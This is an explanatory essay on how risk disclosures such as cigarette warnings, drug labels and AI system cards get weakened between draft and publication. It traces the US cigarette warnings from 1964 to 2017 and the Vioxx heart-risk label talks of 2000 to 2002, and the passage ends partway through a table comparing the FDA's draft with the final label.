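# How Risk Disclosures Are Weakened Between Drafting and Publication

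## What weakening a disclosure means and how it can be detected

A risk disclosure is a published text in which a manufacturer, an agency or an assessor states the harms a product may cause. Examples include cigarette packet warnings and drug labels. In the United States, a drug's label is its full official prescribing information, whose text the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agree on. The most serious dangers go into a boxed warning at the top. Regulators and chemical companies also write risk assessments, in which they judge what harm a substance can do, to whom and at what level of exposure. Patients, smokers and factory workers can seldom check these disclosures for themselves because they have no access to the trials or animal studies, so they have to rely on the published text.

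Organisations rarely publish a risk disclosure as its author first wrote it. Colleagues, lawyers and outside bodies revise the draft, and many of their changes improve it. Weakening is a change between draft and publication that leaves readers with a lower estimate of the risk than the drafters' evidence supported. The published text should be judged against that evidence, and the draft matters only as a guide to it. If a toxicologist overstated a danger and an editor reduced the claim to what the data support, the published text is milder and also better. Editors also have to guard against over-warning, which is warning so strongly or so often that people ignore warnings or avoid something that would help them.

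AI developers have adopted the form more recently. They publish a system card, or model card, with an AI model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. *Knowledge Cards* (2026), a paper on AI documentation, traces the practice to a 2019 proposal for cards that would describe a model's intended use, performance across groups and known limitations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), publishing pre-release test results in this way has become common, and the European Union's AI Act and a California statute, SB 53, require developers to share information about risks in some cases. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer makes its case for how large the severe risks from its models are. Either kind of document may contain redactions, meaning that the public version omits text that appears in a fuller private version.

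### From the draft to the published text

A technical author, such as a toxicologist, a medical reviewer or an engineer who ran the tests, writes the first version. A manager then checks that it is consistent with the organisation's other statements and often considers its consequences. Lawyers look for sentences that the organisation could not prove or that a plaintiff could quote in court. Communications staff shorten and simplify the text. An outside party then has a say. For a drug label, this is the regulator. For a regulator's own assessment, it is often the company whose product is under review, and for government-funded research, it is the ministry. An AI developer may bring in an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests its models or reviews its risk claims.

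Some of the best evidence on how people behave between drafting and publication comes from the evaluation of government programmes, where an expert also writes the draft and a body with a stake in the conclusion also comments on it. *Evaluation under contract*, by the LSE GV314 Group, surveyed 204 British academics who had done such work. They described quite different interests within government departments. Officials in charge of research often sided with the researchers, and some saw themselves as protecting the findings from colleagues. Officials responsible for the policy were harder to deal with. Ministers were concerned about press coverage, and the people who ran the programme sometimes sat on the steering group that discussed the draft. One academic added an analysis because an official insisted on it, and the same official then wanted it removed from the report because it did not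 make the programme look good. The academic refused. The department's team emailed and telephoned four or five times a day, and eventually the figures were removed from the executive summary.

Saying "the agency changed it" seldom fully explains who weakened a text, because the person who pressed for a change, the person who agreed to it and the person who typed it may work in three different offices.

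### Seven kinds of change

The table below sorts the changes into seven kinds. Its examples all start from the same draft sentence about an imaginary varnish: "The vapour causes liver damage in workers who breathe it for more than a year."

| Kind of change | What the public gets |
|---|---|
| Deletion | A safety sheet that covers skin irritation only. |
| Hedging | "The vapour may be associated with changes in liver function." |
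| Offsetting with reassurance | The draft sentence, followed by "Professionals have relied on this varnish for forty years." |
| Moving to a less prominent place | The draft sentence, unchanged, on page 14 of a leaflet and no longer on the tin. |
| Narrowing the scope | "The vapour causes liver damage in workers who spray the varnish in closed rooms," although painters who used brushes fell ill as well. |
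| Delay | The draft sentence, word for word, two years after the author finished it. |
| Publishing a conclusion without its evidence | "We have assessed effects on the liver and consider the risk acceptable," with no study and no figure. |

A fact-checker would pass nearly all of these, because hardly any contains a false sentence. Delay and relocation do not alter the wording, so a comparison of the two texts would miss them unless the reader also checked dates and page numbers. In practice the kinds occur together. An academic in the LSE survey described a department that, in a single exchange, wanted wording changed and "certain things emphasised and certain things omitted".

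Each kind of change also has an honest use. Hedging is right when a study shows only that two things occur together. An editor may narrow a claim because the data on brush painters turned out to be worthless, or delay a text while a statistician reruns the analysis. Evidence may be withheld because it would identify a patient. Moving a minor warning off the front of a tin can make the major one easier to see. So a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether a change was a weakening or a correction.

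### Telling weakening from correction

Three questions help to distinguish weakening a disclosure from legitimately revising it. Did new evidence or an identifiable error justify the change? Did the author agree to it? Did the person responsible record the reason?

Changing "causes" to "may be associated with" in the varnish disclosure could be a correction or a weakening, depending on how the change came about. It is a correction if a reviewer pointed out that the study hadn't accounted for the workers' heavy drinking, the toxicologist agreed, and a note in the file explains this. If the sales director phoned to ask for it, the toxicologist objected, and the file doesn't explain the change, the same wording is a weakening.

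American rules for government science have contained each part of this test. The NSTC's *Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023), a model policy from the White House council that coordinates science across agencies, barred officials from altering findings, and from changing how a scientist presented them without that scientist's agreement. It also barred delay and suppression "without scientific justification", which implies that a scientific reason can justify either. An executive order revoked the Biden-era integrity policies in May 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then went back to its 2012 rules, as E&E News reported in *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy*. Those rules, the EPA's *Scientific Integrity Policy* (2012), still call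 it essential that officials "not suppress or alter scientific findings".

The FDA's regulations are unusually exact about recording reasons. The text on FindLaw requires the file on every significant decision to show important differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Nobody may alter or remove a signed document, and any revision must be made in a new one. The FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), the drug centre's procedure, also requires the decision-maker to write a memorandum giving the reasons and explaining how they weighed any disagreement.

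A draft's conclusion can be reversed for a good reason. In 2013, staff at two federal wildlife services drafted opinions concluding that a planned EPA rule would jeopardize protected species. The rule covered the structures through which industrial plants draw cooling water, which trap and kill aquatic animals. The final opinion, in 2014, found no jeopardy. The Justice Department's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling* explains that the EPA had revised the rule in between. The drafts and the final opinion therefore judged different rules, although a side-by-side comparison looks like a clear case of weakening.

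In evaluation research, Pleger and Sager (2018), in *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion*, proposed a model that separates constructive from destructive pressure on the writer of a report. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022), in *Don't you forget about me*, set out its three questions, which ask whether the person exerting influence is aware of doing so, whether the consequences lower the quality of the work, and whether they violate scientific standards. The more often the answer is yes, the more destructive the influence. A client who bends the interpretation compromises the writer's independence, unlike one who corrects a factual error. The model is useful to a writer under pressure, who knows the people involved, but it is harder for an outsider with two versions of a text to apply, because awareness is a state of mind. The LSE group compared the same difficulty to proving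 *mens rea*, the guilty mind of criminal law, and looked instead at conduct, where evidence, agreement and a written reason at least leave traces.

Agreement is the weakest of the three, because authors depend on their employers and clients. Of the 89 academics in the LSE survey whom a department had asked for changes, 74% compromised, 20% simply made the changes and 5% refused. Many said they gave way on cosmetic points and held firm on substance, which may be true, but this is their own account. The FDA's procedure asks staff for "alignment", which it defines as support for a decision and not necessarily agreement with it. Authors can also be wrong to object, since a change that the evidence supports is a correction even if the author resents it. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019), an article in the *American Journal of Evaluation*, rejects any distortion of findings but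 holds that evaluators should be as open to criticism as anyone else.

A missing record does not by itself show that a disclosure was weakened. In June 2026, BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* reported that a former acting head of the FDA's drug centre had overruled career scientists without documenting the evidence. The decision was meant to stop an approval, so it favoured caution, whatever its merits. Missing documentation is a sign of bad procedure whichever way a decision goes, but to call a change a weakening, one must also show that it led readers to underestimate the risk.

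### How drafts come to light

Most drafts stay inside the organization that wrote them. Companies have no general duty to disclose theirs, and in the cooling-water case the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in 2021 that the wildlife services could refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for their drafts. The Justice Department notes that a draft can remain private even if it reflects an agency's last view of a proposal, as long as the agency never settled on that view as its own.

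Outsiders mostly learn of earlier versions in five ways. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its files. Legislators can demand documents for an inquiry. An inspector general, an independent investigator inside a US government agency who reports to its head and to Congress, can interview staff and read their email. Employees can leak drafts. Sometimes two versions are public, and anyone can compare them.

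Most health research on internal company documents uses documents from lawsuits. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, found 361 such studies published between 1982 and 2011. About 97% used documents from litigation, and 90% concerned tobacco. Only 20 used pharmaceutical companies' documents. More documents have become available since then. By April 2023, one archive held more than 3 million opioid-industry documents made public through lawsuits, according to *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals*. Dong and Gagnon (2025), in *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, found only 18 such studies of the chemical industry, of which 15 used litigation documents and seven used leaked memos.

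This creates a serious selection bias. Lawyers sue after people have fallen ill or died, and legislators and journalists start asking questions at about the same point, so the known cases are overwhelmingly those that ended in scandal. Nobody goes to court to obtain the draft of a warning that an editor properly corrected, and a text weakened without visible harm leaves no more trace than an honest correction. Records can also be uneven within a single company. Researchers who studied British American Tobacco's lobbying in China, in *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China*, had limited access to papers from its Chinese subsidiary because the plaintiffs whose lawsuits opened the company's files had not named that subsidiary as a defendant. The lack of Chinese documents is therefore not evidence of how the subsidiary behaved.

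Documented cases can show how weakening happens, who does it and what reasons they give, but not how common it is, because the record doesn't include how many disclosures went through editing without being weakened.

Openly comparing versions of a disclosure would help detect weakening without waiting for a disaster, but someone has to keep the versions, and AI developers do this inconsistently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes documentation scattered across white papers, code repositories, system cards and blog posts, with version records "ad hoc or entirely absent". Readers may struggle to find out what a system card contained last month, let alone in its first draft.

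### What surveys can add

Anonymous surveys come closest to a base rate, because they also reach people whose work never became a scandal. In the EPA's *Reporting & Addressing Lapses in Scientific Integrity Questions (30-46)* (2023), 2,668 employees answered questions about 2019 and 2020. Of these, 137 (5%) said they had been pressured to misrepresent or inappropriately alter conclusions in scientific products without scientific justification, and 182 (7%) said the same about policy documents. Excluding the thousand or so who answered "N/A" to each question, the shares are 8% and 11%. The survey also found that 436 employees had an allegation about scientific integrity that they had not reported, and 187 of those allegations concerned the suppression or delay of a report or other scientific information.

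Surveys of FDA scientists give roughly similar figures but rest on weaker samples. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, wrote to 5,918 FDA scientists and received 997 replies. According to California Healthline's *FDA Scientists Report Pressure To Alter Findings*, 15% of respondents had been asked to exclude or alter technical information or conclusions for non-scientific reasons. In a repeat survey in 2011, summarised in UCS (2019), 10% had received such requests frequently or occasionally. Because five in six scientists did not reply to the first survey, the true share could be much lower if those with a grievance were more likely to reply, or higher if fear kept people from replying.

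Reported rates of pressure are higher among professional evaluators. Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, found that 42% of the American evaluators who answered had at some time been pressured to misrepresent findings, usually to make results look more positive or less negative than the evaluator thought right. Part of the difference from the EPA's figure arises because the EPA asked about a two-year period, while Morris and Clark set no time limit. In the LSE survey, 33% of academics had received one or two requests for substantial changes to their findings, and another 19% had received more. That question did not distinguish justified requests from unjustified ones.

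Evidence of pressure also doesn't show that a text was weakened. The LSE group found no statistically significant link between requests for changes and reports that supported the government's policy. The academics may have resisted the requests, or the sample may have been too small to show the effect. None of these surveys was designed to reach the people inside companies who draft disclosures for cigarette packets, drug labels and system cards.

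## Cigarette warnings in the United States, 1964 to 2017

Cigarette warnings are easier to follow from draft to publication than most disclosures, because Congress settled their wording in public and many of the drafts survive. No federal law required manufacturers to print a warning until 1966. *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* (Klebe, 1979) traces the early bills from stage to stage. It was written for the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analyses for members of Congress. The table lists the main versions in order, ending with a statement that a court ordered the companies to publish.

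| Date | Whose text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| June 1964 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule | Smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases" |
| January 1965 | Senate bill as introduced | "Warning: Continual Cigarette Smoking May be Hazardous to Your Health" |
| July 1965 | Law | "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" |
| June 1969 | House bill | The Surgeon General has determined that smoking "Is Dangerous to Your Health and May Cause Lung Cancer or Other Diseases" |
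| December 1969 | Senate committee's bill | "Warning: Excessive Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous To Your Health" |
| April 1970 | Law | "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health" |
| October 1984 | Law (first of four rotating warnings) | "Smoking Causes Lung Cancer, Heart Disease, Emphysema, And May Complicate Pregnancy" |
| November 2017 | Court-ordered statement | "Smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans. Every day." |

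### The 1964 rule and the 1965 Act

The evidence needed to judge the early warnings was public from January 1964. A committee of ten physicians and scientists, chosen by Surgeon General Luther Terry, reported that smoking was causally related to lung cancer in men and was the most important cause of chronic bronchitis in the country. The committee also associated smoking with a 70% increase in men's death rates at a given age, and with a smaller increase in women's. The tobacco industry, health organisations and federal agencies had all reviewed the list of candidates for the committee, and each group could veto a name without giving a reason.

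A week later, the FTC, which polices deceptive advertising, announced that it intended to require warnings, and it issued its rule on 23 June. The rule, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's later decision on whether smokers could sue, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), would have required manufacturers to disclose the danger of death from cancer "clearly and prominently" on every pack and in all advertising. *Trade Regulation* (Ravech, 1964), a law review note written that autumn, set out the FTC's reasoning. The FTC held that an advertiser who describes the pleasure of so hazardous a product but leaves out the danger gives the false impression that smoking is harmless, so the omission is itself deceptive.

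The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising* (1964) includes several statements from businesses that depended on cigarettes, explaining why they opposed cigarette warnings. The Television Bureau of Advertising admitted that its members might lose more than $130 million a year, but said that its main concern was the precedent. It argued that everyone knows cars can kill, yet car manufacturers don't have to say so in their advertisements. It thought that probably every smoker in the country knew the case against cigarettes. The FTC had already rejected that defence because it considered the public's awareness vague and short-lived. The National Association of Tobacco Distributors predicted that labels would deter few adults and would make smoking a badge of maturity for the young. The claim that warnings could backfire deserves testing, but the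 association cited only its trade's experience. It also called the danger "alleged" and warned of harm to 1.5 million retail outlets.

The industry's lawyers raised a different objection, that the FTC had no power to make such a rule. Ravech had some sympathy with this, since the agency had issued its first rules of this kind only the year before, but he expected the courts to side with the FTC if Congress did nothing. The industry therefore had reason to want Congress to act. The historian Sarah Milov told Friedman, a journalist writing for History.com, that the companies believed lawmakers would protect their interests.

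The House committee opened hearings on the day the FTC issued its rule, and on 19 August it asked the agency to postpone enforcement for six months because several bills were pending and little time remained in the session. The FTC agreed within days. According to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*, the industry then reportedly decided to accept a weak label on packs if the same law prevented any regulation of advertising. The commission itself used the word "reportedly" and took its account of the lobbying largely from a 1969 book, so the bargain is less certain than the law that followed, which included both terms.

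Senator Warren Magnuson, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the bill in January 1965. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, his first version warned only against "continual" smoking, which implied that occasional smoking was safe. His committee strengthened the sentence by removing that word. It also changed "Warning" to "Caution" and dropped a requirement to print each brand's tar and nicotine yield. None of the 1965 bills that Klebe describes put "death" or "cancer" on the packet, although one, by Senator Maurine Neuberger, would have left the wording to the FTC.

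The two chambers disagreed mainly about advertising. The Senate wanted to bar the FTC for three years from requiring warnings in advertisements, and the House wanted to bar it permanently. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, called the Senate's bill "at least tolerable" and urged a presidential veto if the House's permanent bar survived. The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, wrote to Magnuson in May that warnings in advertisements would inform the public more fully than labels alone. He asked Congress to leave the agency free to act, though he was prepared to accept the three-year bar. The conference committee reconciled the two bills with a bar of about four years. Some members of both chambers asked President Johnson to veto the final bill, writing that it "protects only the cigarette industry". Johnson signed it on 27 July.

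The *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) replaced "may cause death from cancer" with "may be hazardous", and it also protected the companies from further warning requirements. Section 5 barred anyone from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on packs, or any such statement in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes. Section 10 ended the advertising provision on 1 July 1969 but set no end date for the provision on packs, so only Congress could require a stronger label. Companies could still print a stronger warning voluntarily. Cigarettes for export needed no warning.

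Congress wanted the bar to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules. This was a real concern, because New York had already legislated and other states were preparing to. But the need for uniformity explains only why there should be one label. Congress could have achieved the same uniformity by requiring the FTC's sentence on every pack.

Judged by the evidence, the 1965 wording weakened the FTC's draft. The committee's findings had not changed since the FTC drafted its rule, and the drafter objected to part of the revision. The industry brought physicians to the hearings who saw no real evidence of harm. Some senators had dismissed the Surgeon General's report as mere statistical association, although it also drew on animal experiments, clinical studies and autopsies. The FTC had already been cautious, writing only that smoking "may" cause death. In 1967 it told Congress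 that there was "virtually no evidence" that the new label had had any significant effect.

### The bill that named lung cancer, 1969 to 1970

As the advertising pause ran out, regulators went further than they had in 1964. In February 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, proposed banning cigarette commercials from radio and television. In May the FTC proposed requiring every advertisement to warn of death from cancer, coronary heart disease, chronic bronchitis, emphysema and other diseases. The California Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising altogether. Congress therefore had to decide whether to renew the protection it had given the industry.

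The House Commerce Committee started from a bill by David Satterfield of Virginia that would in effect have extended the 1965 Act. The committee added a much stronger label, which named lung cancer, in exchange for six more years in which federal agencies could not require warnings in advertisements. A minority of the committee objected that federal health agencies could condemn smoking while regulators could not make the companies disclose the hazards those agencies had identified. On 18 June the House defeated several amendments that would have lifted the restriction on regulators or required warnings in advertisements, and passed the bill.

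The Senate Commerce Committee's version, in December, banned broadcast advertising and cut the pause on FTC action to 18 months, but its label no longer mentioned cancer and warned only against "excessive" smoking. Senator Frank Moss had "excessive" removed on the floor. The conference committee then took the reference to the Surgeon General from the House's label and ended the sentence where the Senate did, at "Dangerous to Your Health". The *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* (1970), which President Nixon signed on 1 April 1970, therefore required a warning that did not mention lung cancer.

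The Senate committee removed the mention of disease, and the conference declined to restore it. Klebe records no reason for either decision. The label was weaker than the House's draft and weaker than the evidence, since the Public Health Service had reported in 1967 that practically none of the earlier deaths from lung cancer would have occurred without smoking. But it was stronger than the label it replaced, because it said "is dangerous" instead of "may be hazardous". The law as a whole also did more to limit cigarette promotion than the House's bill, which would have kept warnings out of advertisements until the mid-1970s and left commercials on the air. Comparing only the labels would therefore make the House seem tougher on the industry than it was.

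The broadcast ban also partly benefited the companies, because it ended a requirement that stations air the case against smoking. In 1967 the FCC had ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must give significant time to that case. Joseph Cullman, speaking for the industry, offered in July 1969 to withdraw the commercials voluntarily by September 1970. In December 1970 the FCC decided that, once the commercials ended, stations could continue to broadcast anti-smoking messages as a public service but would no longer be required to.

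The 1970 Act barred the FTC from requiring warnings in print advertisements until July 1971 and required it to notify Congress six months before any rule took effect. As the Supreme Court notes, the agency extended the warning to print advertisements in 1972, seven years after its original rule would have done so. This was weakening by delay, as described in the previous section.

The conferees also changed the wording that limited state regulation of cigarette advertising. The Senate's bill barred the states from regulating it on health grounds by "statute or regulation", while the final text barred any requirement or prohibition imposed under "State law". Two decades later, a court decided much of a smoker's lawsuit on the basis of that phrase.

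### Four rotating warnings, 1984

Smokers stop noticing a warning that never changes, so the *Comprehensive Smoking Education Act* (1984) required four warnings, which each brand had to rotate every quarter. It was the first law to require American packs to name lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema and to state that smoking "causes" them. Another of the warnings used the more cautious phrase "may result in" for injury to the fetus, premature birth and low birth weight.

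The other two warnings were milder. "Quitting Smoking Now Greatly Reduces Serious Risks to Your Health" is accurate and useful to a smoker, but it doesn't name any of the risks. "Cigarette Smoke Contains Carbon Monoxide" doesn't mention any harm, so a reader needed some knowledge of chemistry or medicine to take it as a warning. Because the four warnings rotated, a smoker who bought the same brand all year would see the list of fatal diseases about a quarter of the time. Congress also kept the label in the same place on the pack and most of its letters the same size, although it made the label in print advertisements 50 percent larger.

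None of the four warnings mentions death or addiction. "Death" had been in the FTC's rule of 1964 and its proposal of 1969, so Congress had passed over that word at least twice before. The Act's legislative record lists a House committee report, a House vote on 10 September 1984, and Senate amendments on 26 September, which the House accepted the same day. The statute prints only the final wording, so it doesn't show who proposed a warning about addiction or who removed it. Congress later adopted warnings on both subjects. The *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (2020), as amended in 2009, prescribes warnings that include "Cigarettes are addictive" and "Smoking can kill you". These had still not reached packs in 2017, because Congress had tied them to picture warnings and an appeals court struck down the government's first set of pictures in 2012.

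Mother Jones' *Tobacco Wars* (1996) credits the 1984 law to Representative Henry Waxman of California, "after a bitter struggle", and describes it as forcing companies to list their ingredients. The law required a list, but only for the health secretary. Companies could submit it jointly and did not have to identify themselves or their brands. The government had to treat the list as a trade secret and keep it in a locked cabinet, with a record of everyone who looked at it. The secretary could report to Congress on an ingredient that posed a health risk, but smokers could not find out what was in their own cigarettes.

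### The mandated text as a defence in court

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and developed lung cancer. She and her husband sued three cigarette manufacturers in New Jersey in 1983, and she died the following year. They argued, among other things, that the companies had failed to warn her adequately. The companies replied that Congress had written the warning and forbidden anyone to require another, so no state court could hold them liable for failing to say more since 1965. The industry had fought the FTC's rule and helped shape the weaker law, which it now used as a defense against smokers' lawsuits.

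The trial judge rejected the defence, but the court of appeals accepted much of it. At the trial that followed, the jury found that one manufacturer, Liggett, had breached its duty to warn before 1966, when there was no federal label. The jury awarded nothing to Cipollone's estate because it assigned her 80% of the responsibility for knowingly running the risk. It awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett's advertising had in effect promised that its cigarettes were safe. In 1992, the Supreme Court had to decide how far the federal Acts barred the remaining claims.

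Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion and treated the two laws differently. The 1965 Act had forbidden regulators to require particular "statements", and the Court held that a claim for damages is not a demand for a particular statement. The companies had been defending lawsuits since the 1950s, but Stevens observed that this appeared to be the first in which they had raised section 5. This suggests that the industry did not think it had bargained for immunity from lawsuits in 1965, though it later argued that the Act had provided it.

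The 1969 text was broader. Stevens reasoned that "State law" includes judge-made law as well as statutes, and noted that the conference had replaced the Senate's narrower phrase. He also reasoned that an award of damages imposes a requirement just as a regulation does. The Act therefore blocked any claim that the companies should have included more or clearer warnings in their advertising and promotion after 1969. It also blocked the claim that cheerful advertisements had neutralised the official label, because a ban on minimising a danger is the converse of a duty to disclose it.

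A smoker could still sue over an express promise, over lies or concealment that amounted to fraud, and over a conspiracy to hide what the companies knew, because a duty not to deceive applies to every seller and has no special connection with smoking. Only four justices supported this middle position in full. Three others would have allowed all the claims, and two would have barred every claim about what the companies had said or failed to say after 1969. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), which concerned "light" cigarettes, the U.S. Supreme Court again allowed a claim of deception under state law.

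As a result, plaintiffs could not argue that an accurate but weak warning should have been stronger. They had to prove that the companies had lied, which made the companies' internal files far more important than the words on the pack.

### The corrective statements, 2006 to 2017

In 1999 the Justice Department sued the major manufacturers for fraud under RICO, a 1970 racketeering law aimed at organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler of the federal district court in Washington found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. She ordered them to publish corrective statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness, the false reassurance of "low tar" and "light" cigarettes, the companies' control of nicotine through cigarette design, and second-hand smoke. The bar on state requirements did not protect the companies, because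 RICO is a federal law.

The appeals court upheld most of Kessler's judgment in 2009, including the principle of corrective statements. It set aside her order to display them in shops, because she had not properly weighed the effect on retailers, who were not parties to the case. Kessler settled the wording in November 2012. Each statement was to begin with a federal court's ruling that the companies "deliberately deceived the American public" about its subject, followed by the words "Here is the truth" and a short list of facts.

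The companies objected under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. They argued that the court was forcing them to confess in public, in language meant to shame them, when a neutral statement of the health facts would serve any legitimate purpose. Kessler answered that these were statements to customers about a product, which American courts allow the government to compel if they are factual and uncontroversial and reasonably related to preventing deception. She said every sentence rested on findings that she had made after a long trial and that the appeals court had left standing, and that the companies' dislike of those findings did not make them opinions.

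The companies won the next appeal on narrower grounds. RICO allows a judge to "prevent and restrain" violations, and in 2015 the appeals court held that this covers only future misconduct. The court reasoned that telling consumers about a seller's past deception would not stop the seller from deceiving them again, so it removed the announcement of deliberate deception but kept the health facts. In 2017 it also removed "Here is the truth", which the companies had attacked as another allusion to past lies.

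The statements began to appear in newspapers and on network television in November 2017. They opened by saying that a federal court had ordered the companies to make them, but did not explain why. The rest was blunter than any warning Congress had put on a packet. The first statement gave the number of people smoking kills each day and said that it kills more people than murder, AIDS, suicide, drugs, car crashes and alcohol combined. The second called smoking "highly addictive".

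The edits on appeal did not weaken the text in the sense used here, because readers of the final version would judge smoking to be as dangerous as readers of Kessler's version would. The judges also published their reasons, which the conferees of 1970 did not do when they left out lung cancer. The public did lose the explanation of why it had taken a court order to get these facts from the manufacturers, and with it a reason to doubt the companies' next assurance. Smokers also waited eleven years after the order for the first advertisement, and during that time packs carried the four warnings of 1984.

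## The heart risk on the Vioxx label, 2000 to 2002

Congress debated the cigarette warning in public, but the FDA and manufacturers negotiate drug labels in private, by letter and conference call, and doctors normally see only the agreed text. The label for Vioxx, a Merck painkiller, is an exception because congressional committees and plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the drafts, the minutes and the company's email. They did so after Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

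Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block both COX-2, an enzyme that drives inflammation, and COX-1, a related enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining and helps blood platelets clump into clots. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocked only COX-2, and Merck hoped it would relieve pain as well as the older drugs without causing ulcers and bleeding. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual cramps. An FDA medical reviewer had noticed more clotting events on Vioxx than on placebo in six-week studies, and wrote that only a larger dataset could settle whether the drug raised the risk.

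### VIGOR and the naproxen argument

The larger dataset came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck designed to measure stomach safety. It enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis and randomly assigned them to 50 mg of Vioxx once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, for a median of nine months. The Vioxx dose was twice the highest approved for long-term use, to make any stomach problem easier to detect. The trial had no placebo group because Merck considered it unethical to leave patients in pain for so long. It also excluded patients who needed low-dose aspirin for their hearts.

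The table combines two sources. Yates, a Merck vice president, sent doctors the results printed on the revised label (Yates, 2002). *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, which Li wrote for the FDA, reports deaths from all causes.

| Patients with the event | Vioxx (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer, perforation or bleed | 56 | 121 |
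| Complicated cases among these | 16 | 37 |
| Serious cardiovascular clotting event | 45 | 19 |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 18 | 4 |
| Fatal heart attack or sudden death | 5 | 4 |
| Stroke caused by a clot | 9 | 8 |
| Death from any cause | 22 | 15 |

Vioxx halved the stomach events, as Merck had hoped, but patients taking it had far more heart attacks. The FDA later put the heart attack rates at 0.5% for Vioxx and 0.1% for the comparison drug, or about 20 patients and 4. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, calculated that if 1,000 patients like those in the trial took Vioxx for a year instead of the comparison drug, about 24 fewer would have a stomach event, including eight fewer with a serious one, and six more would have a heart attack.

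The trial report published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 included only 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern about three heart attacks it had left out. The researchers replied that these had occurred after the cutoff date they had set in advance for counting cardiovascular events.

Merck's explanation was that naproxen had protected the heart. Like aspirin, naproxen taken twice a day stops platelets from clumping, and Vioxx does not. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the gap could in principle have come from either drug. Merck therefore looked at two trials of Vioxx against a placebo in elderly people with memory impairment or early Alzheimer's disease, and found no excess of cardiovascular events. Merck's scientists had also predicted in 1996, before VIGOR, that patients on Vioxx would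 have more heart attacks than patients on an aspirin-like drug.

Naproxen may have contributed to the gap in heart attacks, but the gap was too large for naproxen to plausibly account for all of it. According to Psaty, the 1996 prediction was a difference of about a third. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in every five, and aspirin prevents about a third at most. Gurkipal Singh of Stanford, a former Merck consultant, added that aspirin disables platelets permanently, while naproxen does so only temporarily.

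### Two years from result to label

Merck announced the results on 27 March 2000. Its press release reported the cardiovascular difference as fewer events on naproxen. On 29 June it submitted the trial to the FDA and asked to remove the standard warning paragraph about stomach ulcers and bleeding from the Vioxx label. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, notes that in the same twelve months Merck also applied to have Vioxx approved for rheumatoid arthritis and marketed the drug aggressively.

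The FDA presented the evidence to its Arthritis Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on 8 February 2001. FDA scientists reported that some smaller trials had results in the same direction as VIGOR's. The committee concluded that doctors should know about the excess of cardiovascular events. That day, Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, emailed his team to praise it for making the FDA's side "look like grade D high school students", according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005).

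The FDA sent Merck its proposed text eight months later, on 15 October 2001. The fullest account of what followed is *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo Representative Henry Waxman wrote for the Democratic members of a House committee after his staff read FDA minutes and more than 20,000 pages of Merck documents. Its commentary is partisan, but it quotes the drafts.

Merck rejected a warning and asked to put the VIGOR findings under "Precautions", a less serious heading. When a colleague called the FDA's proposal ugly, Scolnick answered that it was "ugly cubed" and that the regulators were "bastards". He later testified that he had used the words out of frustration and regretted them. The company also wanted to add data from the unfinished Alzheimer's trials, but in January 2002 the FDA advised it to wait until the trials were complete. In February Merck offered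 pooled results from the studies done before approval. The FDA rejected these because the trials differed in design, length, dose and comparison drug.

On 15 February the FDA asked for a Kaplan-Meier curve, a graph of the share of patients who have had an event as time passes. It would have shown the gap between the two drugs widening the longer people took them. FDA officials called it the best way to display the data, but Merck objected. On 25 February Scolnick told colleagues that getting the risk into Precautions would be a miracle, according to Fox News' *Merck Exec*. On 8 April the Pink Sheet's *Vioxx VIGOR Label Talks Proceeding; Merck “Confident” Of Positive Outcome* (2002) reported that the talks were still going on. Three days later the FDA approved the new label, without the curve and with the risk under Precautions.

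### The October draft and the April label

| | FDA's proposal, October 2001 | Label, April 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Warnings | Precautions |
| Who needs caution | Patients at risk of clotting events, such as those with a past heart attack, angina, high blood pressure or heart failure | Patients with a history of ischaemic heart disease (narrowed heart arteries) |
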